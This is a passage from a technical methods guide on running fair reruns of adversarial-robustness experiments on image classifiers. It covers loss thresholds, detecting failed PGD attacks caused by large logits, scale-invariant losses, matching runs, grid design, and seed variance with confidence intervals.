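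Weight decay isn't necessary for late gains, since Humayun and colleagues used none outside their MNIST experiments. Its effect on the timing is unclear. Their summary table lists stronger decay as delaying the gain on MNIST, but in a CIFAR-10 network, different amounts of decay either delayed or hastened the second fall in local complexity. Patel and Montúfar found that stronger decay made the fall happen earlier in a two-layer MNIST network and led to lower local complexity at the end. They also derived an informal upper limit on local complexity proportional to $\log(1/\lambda)$, so raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowers the limit by only a quarter. Most of these results are about local complexity, so they don't establish how much weight decay would change robust accuracy.

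In standard training, a loss threshold that stops a network soon after it fits its data could end training before a later gain in robustness. In adversarial training, the same threshold could stop the network before robust overfitting lowers its robustness score.

### Measuring the loss

A loss threshold of 0.1 is ambiguous unless researchers state which loss they measured. In adversarial training, the loss on attacked images is higher than the loss on clean ones, and it depends on the attack. A weaker attack finds less harmful perturbations, so the same network reaches the threshold sooner. Methods with different objectives also need a common measure. For example, the TRADES loss contains a stability term that ordinary PGD training lacks, so a fair comparison would apply the threshold to something like each method's cross-entropy on images from the same fixed PGD attack.

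Some losses can't reach a low threshold. Label smoothing of 0.1 with ten classes gives the correct class a target probability of 0.91 and each other class 0.01. The lowest possible cross-entropy against those targets is about 0.50, so a threshold of 0.1 makes sense only if the researcher measures the loss against the original labels.

Whether the loss includes the weight decay penalty can matter even more. For the CIFAR-10 network that Ghiasi and colleagues trained with the best fixed λ, the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ was about 0.56. With the penalty included, this network's loss could not have fallen to a threshold of 0.1 even if the network had fitted its data perfectly. Leaving the penalty out avoids this problem and makes runs with different λ comparable. With PyTorch's SGD, the loss already excludes the penalty when users set weight decay through the optimiser.

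The loss on a single batch is too noisy to use for deciding when to stop. Suppose the target loss is 0.1, the true average is still 0.15, and the losses of individual images have a standard deviation of 0.6. The average over a batch of 128 then has a standard error of about 0.05, so roughly one batch in six would fall below the target by chance. A rule that stops at the first such batch would nearly always stop too early. Averaging over the whole epoch removes most of this noise, but it mixes losses from the start of the epoch with losses from the end, when the network is better.

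Freezing the weights and computing the loss on the whole training set gives a cleaner measurement. With a ten-step attack, this takes almost as much computation as another epoch of training. Using a fixed sample of 5,000 training images takes a tenth as much and, in the same example, estimates the loss with a standard error below 0.01.

Training can overshoot the threshold when the loss falls quickly, even if the loss is measured exactly. After a drop in the learning rate, the loss might go from 0.14 to 0.06 in one epoch, so the saved network would be well past a threshold of 0.1. Researchers can save checkpoints more often around the drop, or estimate robust accuracy at the threshold from the checkpoints on either side. Requiring the loss to stay below the threshold for two or three measurements also guards against stopping at a brief dip in an unstable run. In experiments by Tsilivis and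 colleagues, sign descent became unstable near convergence on 10,000 unperturbed images. This produced a gap between the algorithms that they treated as an artefact.

### Runs that never reach the threshold

Strong weight decay can put a low loss permanently out of reach. Consider a homogeneous network that minimises the average exponential loss plus the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. At the minimum, scaling all the weights slightly up or down must not improve the total, which requires

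$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_n e^{-q_n} = \frac{\lambda\,\|\theta\|^2}{k},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The right side is positive, so the loss can't go to zero. For instance, with four layers, $\lambda = 0.0005$, a squared norm of 400 and equal margins on all examples, the loss settles at about 0.011. This network would pass a threshold of 0.1 but never reach 0.001, however long it trained.

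Leaving such runs out would bias the comparison towards settings that fit the data easily. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) shows how misleading an average over only the successful runs can be. It gave each network 400,000 steps to reach high test accuracy and marked the runs that failed. Among successful runs, the average delay between fitting the training data and generalising was about 33,000 steps for networks with eight layers and 72,000 for networks with two. The eight-layer networks look better on that measure, but two of their five runs failed, compared with one of five for the two-layer networks. All five runs with four layers failed, so they have no average delay.

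The same practice works for robustness. A paper can state the cap on training length, report how many runs hit it, and give those runs' final loss and robust accuracy separately. It can also compare all the runs at a higher loss that every one of them reached.

### An invented example of a reversed ranking

Suppose two algorithms, A and B, train the same small network adversarially on handwritten digits. The invented numbers in this table show robust test accuracy when each run first reaches a given loss on attacked training images.

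| Training loss | Epoch, A | Robust accuracy, A | Epoch, B | Robust accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 84% | 30 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 30 | 86% | 70 | 86% |
| 0.001 | 90 | 83% | 160 | 88% |

A leads by three points at a loss of 0.1, but B leads by five at 0.001, because A has begun to overfit while B is still improving. After 30 epochs, A would lead by five points, since B has barely reached a loss of 0.1 by then.

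More random seeds wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both rankings would probably hold up. If results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, and each figure were an average of three runs, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.8 points. The leads at 0.1 and 0.001 are both well above that.

A researcher who saw these results before choosing a threshold could present either algorithm as more robust. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this, but readers would still see only one of the two rankings. Reporting all three rows would show that A becomes robust sooner and that B is more robust once both have fitted the training data closely.

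## Checking that the attack works equally well on every rerun

Comparing the robust accuracy of two networks is fair only if the attack works equally well against both. Training settings can change this by changing the scale of the logits. Longer training can keep enlarging the logits after a network has fitted its data, and weaker weight decay lets the weights grow larger. If the logits become large enough, PGD no longer gets a usable gradient, and the measured robust accuracy is too high.

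### How large logits disable an attack

Suppose a network has two classes, with logit $z_y$ for the correct class, $z_o$ for the other, and logit margin $m = z_y - z_o$. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient with respect to the input are

$$\ell = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \nabla_x \ell = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + p_o\,\nabla_x z_o,$$

where $p_y$ and $p_o$ are the probabilities that the network gives to the two classes. In exact arithmetic, $1-p_y$ and $p_o$ both equal $1/(1+e^m)$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large. This factor is 0.0067 at $m=5$, about $4\times10^{-8}$ at $m=17$ and about $7\times10^{-46}$ at $m=104$.

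PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient weakens the attack only when rounding turns some or all of it to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 near $m=17$, and the first term of the gradient disappears. The remaining term still lets the attack raise the wrong class's score, but the attack no longer has a gradient for lowering the correct class's score. Near $m=104$, $p_o$ also rounds to zero, which makes the whole gradient zero, and PGD stops changing the image.

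These limits depend on the number format:

| Format | Margin at which $p_y$ rounds to 1 | Margin at which the whole gradient vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | about 8 | about 17 |
| 32-bit | about 17 | about 104 |
| 64-bit | about 37 | about 745 |

The second limit can be lower in practice. For instance, some systems treat the very smallest 32-bit numbers as zero, which lowers it from 104 to about 87.

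Dividing all the logits by 10 reduces a margin of 104 to 10.4, where the factor is about 0.00003 and easy to store. This improves the attack without changing the network's predictions or its true robustness. The reverse can happen between reruns if the weights grow. In a four-layer network without bias terms, making all the weights 50% larger multiplies the logits by about five, so a margin of 21 becomes 106.

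*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network from a published defence. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely worked, but rescaling alone made it far more effective. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. The defence's own paper had reported 43.17%, so someone who repeated the evaluation with ordinary PGD might have concluded that robustness had nearly doubled.

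Failures this complete are less likely after ordinary adversarial training, which tends to leave networks uncertain about attacked images. They are more likely when standard training continues to a very low loss. One of Lyu and Li's networks reached a loss of $10^{-120}$, which requires every training image to have a margin above 260.

### Losses that don't depend on the scale

An attack doesn't have to use the loss that trained the network. The C&W loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. Its gradient doesn't shrink as the margin grows. The loss still scales with the logits, though, so extreme scaling could in principle cause problems too.

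Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), removes the scale altogether. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

For logits of 6, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the DLR is $-4/5$. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives $-400/500$, the same value, although the margin has grown from 4 to 400. The DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive when the attack succeeds. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The DLR uses the third-highest logit, which a two-class problem doesn't have, so researchers need another loss there, such as C&W.

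The choice of loss can affect an attack's strength more than how the step size is set. Croce and Hein tested 43 networks with several fixed-step versions of PGD. The version that was most often the strongest reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with DLR loss. AutoAttack's adaptive step size lowered these averages only to 54.00% and 48.53%.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept the cross-entropy loss but rescaled the logits before every step. Their attack divides the logits by the gap between the two highest, then multiplies them by a factor chosen to maximize the most useful part of the gradient. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for five of their CIFAR-10 networks under 100 steps of PGD with each loss. MMA is a training method meant to push the decision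 boundary away from the images. The last row is the network that Croce and Hein rescaled.

| Network | Cross-entropy | C&W | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | 56.85 | 55.22 | 55.97 | 53.66 | 53.42 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| FastAT | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
| MMA | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
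| Rescaled by Croce and Hein | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.12 | 39.77 |

MMA's robust accuracy is 1.9 points higher than FastAT's under ordinary cross-entropy PGD, but 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack. None of the four 100-step attacks reveals this weakness. When Croce and Hein tested another MMA network, aiming the scale-invariant DLR loss at individual wrong classes lowered robust accuracy from 50.26% to 41.74%, so using a scale-invariant loss was not enough without specific targets.

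Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the cross-entropy attack to rounding errors. This explanation fits the last row well, but it may not account for the gaps of two or three points on the first three networks. Rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which would alter the attack's direction even in exact arithmetic. Repeating the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help distinguish the two explanations.

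### Comparing with a gradient-free attack

Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, makes random changes to an image and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake. Vanishing gradients don't affect it, but it uses less information than PGD, so on CIFAR-10 it normally fools the network on fewer images. On the network from Rice and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured 61.37% robust accuracy under Square Attack and 57.00% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack. If Square Attack does much better than PGD, PGD is probably failing.

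This happened with a defence whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes. The two PGD attacks in AutoAttack left robust accuracies of 39.99% and 32.34%, and FAB caused no additional misclassifications. Square Attack lowered robust accuracy to 20.44%. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, it lowered robust accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so the full AutoAttack result of 18.50% was too high.

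The comparison is less clear on MNIST, where Square Attack was often the strongest of the four attacks, even against ordinary adversarially trained networks. It beat the gradient attacks by two points on the network from Madry and colleagues, so a small lead on MNIST is only weak evidence that the gradient attacks are failing.

Routine training settings can also decide whether PGD works. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and selected checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave these results, in percent:

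| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable run's accuracy is 4.3 points higher than the stable run's under PGD-10, but only about half as high under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points above its Square Attack accuracy. With a weight of 3 on the stability term in the TRADES loss, all ten runs with batches of 128 were unstable, compared with seven of ten with batches of 256 and none with batches of 512. At a batch size of 128, lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.01 also reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to zero. A researcher who changed only the batch size and measured only PGD-10 accuracy could easily mistake a failed attack for an improvement in robustness.

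These runs kept the learning rate constant. With the usual learning rate drops, the problem disappeared in three runs at a weight of 3 but affected all three runs at a weight of 1. It was also rarer on CIFAR-10, where it affected one of six runs at a weight of 1 and none at higher weights.

Large logits don't seem to be the cause here. Li and colleagues found that the loss around an image had become very uneven, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the next. They tracked this with a measure of how far the attack is from converging,

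$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g\rangle,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation that the attack found and $g$ is the gradient at the perturbed image. The measure estimates how much higher the loss could go if the gradient stayed constant. It rose sharply when the runs became unstable, while PGD-10 accuracy barely moved. But it equals zero when the gradient has vanished, so it would miss the failure that large logits cause.

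### Attacks that disagree about a training change

Attacks can also give conflicting results when none of them fails outright. Pang and colleagues tested a method that ends the training attack early, allowing it at most a few more steps once it has fooled the network. This allowance grows by one step at each of two chosen epochs. The table shows the changes in accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, compared with ordinary PGD training.

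| Network | Epochs at which the allowance grows | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40, 70 | +4.00 | −0.93 | −1.91 |
| ResNet-18 | 40, 100 | +4.04 | −0.36 | −2.47 |
| ResNet-18 | 60, 100 | +3.15 | −0.68 | −2.55 |
| WRN-34-10 | 40, 70 | +2.22 | −0.54 | −2.00 |
| WRN-34-10 | 40, 100 | +2.18 | −1.11 | −2.75 |
| WRN-34-10 | 60, 100 | +2.74 | −0.19 | −2.38 |

The last row shows higher clean accuracy with almost no loss of robust accuracy under PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, the loss of robust accuracy is about as large as the gain in clean accuracy. One possible reason is that training with weaker attacks makes the network resist the perturbations that PGD finds easily but leaves it vulnerable to others that a better search can find. The experiment doesn't test this. The gain from stronger weight decay was more consistent across the two attacks.

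### Floor effects

An attack can also be too strong for comparing networks. If the attacker's budget, the radius of the allowed perturbations, is large enough to fool every network on nearly every image, all the scores are close to zero, and this floor effect hides real differences between the networks.

In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different shares of attacked images in each batch. They measured robust accuracy at four attack budgets.

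| Attack budget | No attacked images | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 47.9 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| 4/255 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 26.3 | 37.1 | 39.0 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 11.3 | 17.9 |
| 16/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Adding 5% attacked images raises robust accuracy by 22 points at 2/255 but by only 0.2 points at the standard budget of 8/255. Someone who tested only the larger budget might conclude that a few attacked images make no difference. The best network also depends on the budget. The network trained with 25% attacked images is slightly ahead at 2/255, while the one trained with 50% leads by 6.6 points at 8/255.

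Barsbey and colleagues used a quarter of the standard perturbation budget for networks given only standard training. A weight decay sweep on such networks needs a similarly reduced budget, because at 8/255 the networks could have zero robust accuracy at every value of λ. Very small budgets cause the opposite problem, since every network then scores close to its clean accuracy.

### A sequence of checks

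These checks are most useful when researchers apply them to every rerun, including those with unsurprising results.

1. Record the logit margins and the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero. If either differs greatly between reruns, repeat the attack with the logits divided by a constant or in 64-bit arithmetic.
2. Add steps and restarts until robust accuracy stops falling. On Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, going from 10 steps to 1,000 lowered it from 53.58% to 52.41%. Doubling the restarts from five to ten then removed only another 0.1 points.
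3. Try several losses, because an attack can level off at the wrong value. Switching the 1,000-step attack on that ResNet-18 from cross-entropy to C&W lowered robust accuracy to 50.55%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 48.51%.
4. Run a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs, and allow it plenty of queries. A weak one offers little reassurance. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the scores of slightly altered images, left the same network at 61.69%.
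5. Test several budgets, including one that no network should survive. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same grey. A network that gives one fixed answer per image can then be right on at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a higher score means that the attack is failing.
6. Test the chosen checkpoint with an attack that played no part in choosing it. Picking the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy favours epochs in which PGD-10 happens to work badly.

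For the final figure, an image should count as robust only if it survives every attack at the stated budget. A fixed sample of 1,000 test images is enough to catch failures as large as those in the unstable TRADES runs, so the first pass through these checks can be done with little computation. Detecting smaller differences between settings requires the full test set.

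## Designing controlled reruns

Anyone who reruns an experiment must decide which settings to vary, which checkpoints to compare and how many seeds to run. Researchers who make these decisions after seeing results can steer the rerun, even unintentionally, towards confirming or refuting the original paper. It is safer to make them in advance, in roughly this order.

1. State the claim exactly, including the attack and the checkpoint. For example, *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tests a method that penalises a network for treating two altered copies of an image differently. On CIFAR-10, the method added 4.7 points of robust accuracy at the best checkpoint and 11.5 at the final one. "The method improves robustness" could refer to either gain.
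2. Decide what would count as an unchanged result. The weakest criterion is that the effect keeps its sign. If the paper compares several methods, the criterion could be that they keep their ranking. A stricter one is that the effect stays within a stated margin, such as one point of the original. If a gain falls from three points to half a point, the sign survives but the claim about size doesn't.
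3. Choose a range for each setting. It should include the values that competing papers use and extend to both sides of the original. Rankings among badly trained networks mean little, so the plan also needs a rule for leaving out extreme settings at which every method fails.
4. Choose what the compared runs should have in common, such as the number of epochs or the training loss.
5. Run several seeds, starting with the original settings. If the original gap doesn't reappear there, its absence under new settings is hard to interpret. Software versions should stay fixed too. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed one ImageNet network's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points.
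6. Report every run, including those that diverged or never reached a training-loss threshold.

### Four ways to match runs

Two methods rarely learn at the same speed or respond to a setting the same way, so no single comparison is fair in every respect.

| What the runs share | What the comparison shows | What can bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of epochs | Which method is more robust after a fixed amount of training | The length may suit one method's learning speed |
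| Training loss | Which is more robust when both fit the training data equally well | The chosen loss may fall near one method's peak |
| Clean accuracy | Which is more robust at the same accuracy on unmodified images | The target may catch the methods at different stages of training |
| Tuning budget | Which gives the better result for the same effort | One method may have fewer settings or a better search range |

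Matching epochs is the simplest option and suits readers who plan to use a recipe as published, but it doesn't always equalise computation. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (Patil, Tuttle and colleagues, 2021) lists FreeAT training as 200 epochs because it makes 25 passes over the data and uses each batch eight times per pass. On the same hardware, those 200 epochs took 66 minutes, while 100 epochs of PGD training took 354.

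Matching training loss removes differences in learning speed, but two methods with the same loss can still be at different points relative to their peak robustness. In the handwritten-digit experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but only gradient descent showed robust overfitting along the way. Some of sign descent's lead may therefore come from gradient descent losing robustness it had gained earlier.

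When methods trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, it is useful to compare them at the same clean accuracy. Otherwise, a method can look more robust simply because it gave up more clean accuracy. However, clean accuracy is a poor guide to the stage of training. During robust overfitting, it can stay almost the same while robust accuracy falls, so two checkpoints with the same clean accuracy can differ greatly in robustness.

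Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, give a more extreme example. They trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds and stopped each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a verification program can prove that no allowed perturbation changes the network's prediction. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but at one perturbation radius, certified robustness differed by 83 percentage points between the most and least robust networks.

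Comparing methods at several levels of clean accuracy is more informative than comparing them at one. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) does this by varying the weight on the TRADES stability term and plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy, with and without the paper's method.

Tuning each method separately with equal effort shows what each can achieve. *DeepOBS* (2019), a set of benchmark tasks for optimisers, recommends giving every method the same computational budget for tuning, particularly when some have more settings than others. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) argues that the computation needed to find good settings is part of an optimiser's performance, and that the best choice depends on how many configurations the user can try. *Descending through a Crowded Valley*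 (2020) therefore compares optimisers at several budgets, from a single run with default settings to a large random search.

A robustness rerun could report the best result after one, five and twenty trials per method. The comparison can still be unfair with equal numbers of trials, because a new method's default settings may come from months of unreported tuning on the same dataset, while the baseline's come from an older paper about a different network.

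### When matching hides the effect

Weight decay can affect robustness by changing how closely a network fits its training data. Comparing runs at equal training loss removes that part of the effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after 110 epochs a network trained with weak decay has a training loss of 0.4 and a robust accuracy of 50%, while one trained with strong decay has a loss of 0.9 and a robust accuracy of 56%. At epoch 101, the weak-decay network also had a loss of 0.9, and its robust accuracy was 55%. The strong-decay network's robust accuracy is therefore six points higher at equal epochs but only one point higher at equal training loss.

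Write $\Delta R$ for the difference in robust accuracy at equal epochs and $\Delta L$ for the difference in training loss. A simple model splits the effect of weight decay into two parts:

$$\Delta R = a + b\,\Delta L.$$

Here $a$ is the difference that remains when the losses are equal, and $b$ is the gain in robust accuracy per unit of extra loss. In the example, $a$ is 1, $\Delta L$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 10. Statisticians call the training loss a mediator, because part of the effect passes through it.

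Both estimates are correct, but they have different uses. Someone choosing λ for a 110-epoch run should expect the six-point difference. Someone testing whether weight decay does anything besides limiting the fit should use the one-point difference, measured at equal loss. Reporting only the equal-loss result could wrongly suggest that weight decay hardly matters.

Matching networks on a mediator can also create new differences. The networks in the example reach equal loss after 101 and 110 epochs, so one has trained for much less time since the learning-rate drop at epoch 100. Keeping only final checkpoints with matching losses would be worse, because it would select strong-decay runs with unusually low loss and weak-decay runs with unusually high loss. Whatever made those losses unusual might also have changed the networks' robustness.

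Matching runs on clean accuracy is less of a problem on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy stayed almost constant when Pang and colleagues changed λ, so matching on it would have removed little of the effect. In general, a rerun that varies weight decay should report results at equal epochs alongside any results at equal loss.

### Changing one setting at a time or running a full grid

Suppose a rerun compares two methods using three values each of weight decay, training length and batch size, with five seeds for each method and combination of settings. Changing one setting at a time requires seven combinations, the original plus two alternatives for each of the three settings, which takes $2 \times 7 \times 5 = 70$ runs. A full grid has $3^3 = 27$ combinations and takes $2 \times 27 \times 5 = 270$ runs.

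Wu and colleagues measured 81 seconds per epoch for PGD training of a ResNet-18 on one GPU, or 4.5 hours for 200 epochs. If runs average 200 epochs, 70 runs would take about 13 days on that GPU, and the full grid of 270 would take about 51. For a WRN-34-10, at 575 seconds per epoch, the full grid would take almost a year.

But changing one setting at a time can miss an interaction, in which the effect of one setting depends on another, as an experiment by Patil and colleagues shows. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using PGD attacks limited by either the $\ell_\infty$ or the $\ell_2$ norm, with and without uniformly distributed random noise added to the images. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly under all three test attacks, which used the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms.

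| Training attack | Without noise | With noise | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 15.0 | 26.6 | +11.6 |
| $\ell_2$ | 25.1 | 25.0 | −0.1 |

A researcher who started from $\ell_\infty$ training without noise and changed one thing at a time would miss the bottom-right result. Switching to $\ell_2$ attacks adds 10.1 points and adding noise adds 11.6, but making both changes gives 25.0%, not the 36.7% predicted by summing the two gains. A researcher who started from $\ell_2$ training instead would conclude that noise is useless. The table doesn't average over seeds, but the prediction is wrong by almost 12 points, far more than variation between seeds could plausibly explain.

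Weight decay and training length probably interact too, since the best λ tends to fall as the number of updates rises. A method could keep its lead under stronger decay alone and under longer training alone, but lose it when both change together.

There are cheaper designs that can still reveal interactions:

- If one of the three settings is the stopping rule, a single run can supply the best checkpoint, the final checkpoint and the first one below a loss threshold. The full grid then needs only 90 training runs.
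- Testing the original combination and the eight combinations of lowest and highest values also takes 90 runs. It shows whether the extremes interact but leaves out most of the middle.
- A full grid with one seed per combination takes 54 runs. Each value of λ then appears in nine runs per method, so the average gap at that λ is less affected by seed noise than a gap from five seeds at one combination. A surprising result in a single cell could be luck, so the researcher should repeat it with new seeds before reporting it.

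The criterion for an unchanged result has to account for the number of combinations in the grid. Suppose one method is truly better by 0.5 points everywhere, and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With five seeds, the observed gap at any one combination has about a 6% chance of having the wrong sign. Across 27 combinations, the chance of at least one reversal is about 79%. Requiring the same sign in every combination would therefore usually reject a claim that is true in all of them. It makes more sense to test the average gap and to look separately for combinations whose gaps clearly differ from it.

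### How much results vary between training seeds

A training seed sets the initial weights, the order of the images and the other random choices in training. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with ordinary PGD training and five times with their method, which replaces one-hot labels with softer ones. Average accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was 52.60% with ordinary training (standard deviation 0.18 points) and 54.91% with their method (0.13 points).

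The paper lists every run, so readers can check its standard deviations. It calculates them by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs. Dividing by one less, as is usual for a small sample, gives 0.20 and 0.14. The paper also cites the smaller figure as evidence that its method is more stable, but five runs are too few to support this. If five runs have a standard deviation of 0.20, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.57.

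Several other papers repeat their training runs. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) does so on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) does so for attacks that change only a few pixels. The table compares their results with those of the studies above.

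| Study | Seeds | Measure | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 5 | PGD accuracy | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* | 5 | AutoAttack accuracy | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* | 5 | PGD accuracy | 0.15 |
| *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* | 3 | Accuracy under sparse attacks | 0.2 to 0.7 |
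| Patil and colleagues | 4 | PGD accuracy, three norms | 0.29 to 0.83 |
| Le and Cao | 10 | Certified robustness, MNIST | 20.5 to 28.9 |

Patil and colleagues attacked only 1,000 test images, which may partly explain why their figures are larger, at about 0.5 points on average. Suppose networks trained with two different seeds disagree on 10% of images, and each is equally likely to be right when they do. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds would then be about 0.2 points on 10,000 images and 0.7 points on 1,000. Using the full test set can therefore reduce apparent seed noise without extra training.

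Le and Cao tested only 100 images per network, but the small sample can't explain the much larger variation they found. When they split the MNIST images into halves, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97, so the seeds had produced networks that really differed in certified robustness.

The choice of radius made the differences between seeds look especially large. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, roughly 30 points for every 0.001. If seeds shifted the radius that each network withstands by only about 0.001, that could therefore produce the standard deviation of 28.9 points at 0.007. On a dataset of Mars photographs, tripling the radius from 0.0003 to 0.0009 lowered the average only from 77.3% to 39.1%, and the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

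Le and Cao compared these figures with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which were at most 9.85 points, and concluded that the gains were probably unconvincing. That conclusion is too strong, because their networks had only standard training, while most of those papers study networks trained or designed for certification, which may vary much less. Averaging over enough seeds can also show that a gain is real even if it is smaller than the standard deviation of a single run. Le and Cao's results do show that researchers can't assume certified robustness varies as little as accuracy under attack.

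Seed noise can also be much larger when adversarial training is unstable. In the unstable TRADES runs that Li and colleagues studied, changing only the seed could halve AutoAttack accuracy. A rerun should estimate seed noise at each new setting rather than use a figure from another paper.

### Attack seeds and repeated tuning

An attack seed controls only the random choices in the attack, such as its starting points. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four trained networks, and the standard deviation was at most 0.018 points. Individual attacks can vary more. *Square Attack* (2019) reports standard deviations of 0.1 points for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and 1.4 points for $\ell_2$ on an adversarially trained MNIST network.

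Attacking one network five times can't replace training five networks. If a paper reports "55.00 ± 0.02" from repeated attacks, the ± 0.02 measures only the noise in the test and doesn't show what another training run would give. AutoAttack is also slow, taking 11.8 hours for one WRN-28-10 in tests by Croce and colleagues, so the time is usually better spent testing another network.

Tuning adds uncertainty of its own. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeated entire searches for good settings on five tasks, none of them involving adversarial training. On average, the choice of settings added as much variance as the choice of initial weights. If a researcher tunes a method once and then runs $k$ seeds, all the runs share whatever was lucky or unlucky about that search. The variance of their average is

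$$\frac{s^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\, s^2,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of one run and $\rho$ is the average correlation between runs. Extra seeds shrink only the $s^2/k$ term. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of seeds would give no more precision than ten complete repetitions that included the tuning.

Repeating the whole search is rarely practical. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours to get 100 results that way, compared with 21 hours when they tuned once. They found that they could improve precision without repeating the search by varying everything else that is random, including the data split, the order of the images and the augmentation. This gave the precision of between two and 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task, while varying only the initial weights gave the precision of two at best, however many runs they added.

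### Confidence intervals for a difference

With $n$ seeds per method and a standard deviation of $s$ within each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two averages is the observed difference plus or minus

$$t\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

For five seeds per method, $t$ is 2.306. A standard deviation of 0.2 points then gives an interval of about ±0.29 points, and 0.5 points gives about ±0.73. With the standard deviation of 28.9 points that Le and Cao found, the interval would be ±42 points. The individual runs from Wu and colleagues give an interval of about ±0.26 points around their gain of 2.31 points, so seed noise can't explain the gain.

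These intervals cover the variation from repeating the training, but not from the choice of test images. If exactly one of two networks is right on 10% of 10,000 images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.3 points from that choice alone. A gain of 0.4 points could therefore be repeatable on the CIFAR-10 test set and still not appear on new photographs of the same kind.

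Comparing single runs is unreliable. In simulations based on their five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues called one method better if it won a single comparison by a margin typical of published improvements. Using this rule, they wrongly found an improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements they considered meaningful.

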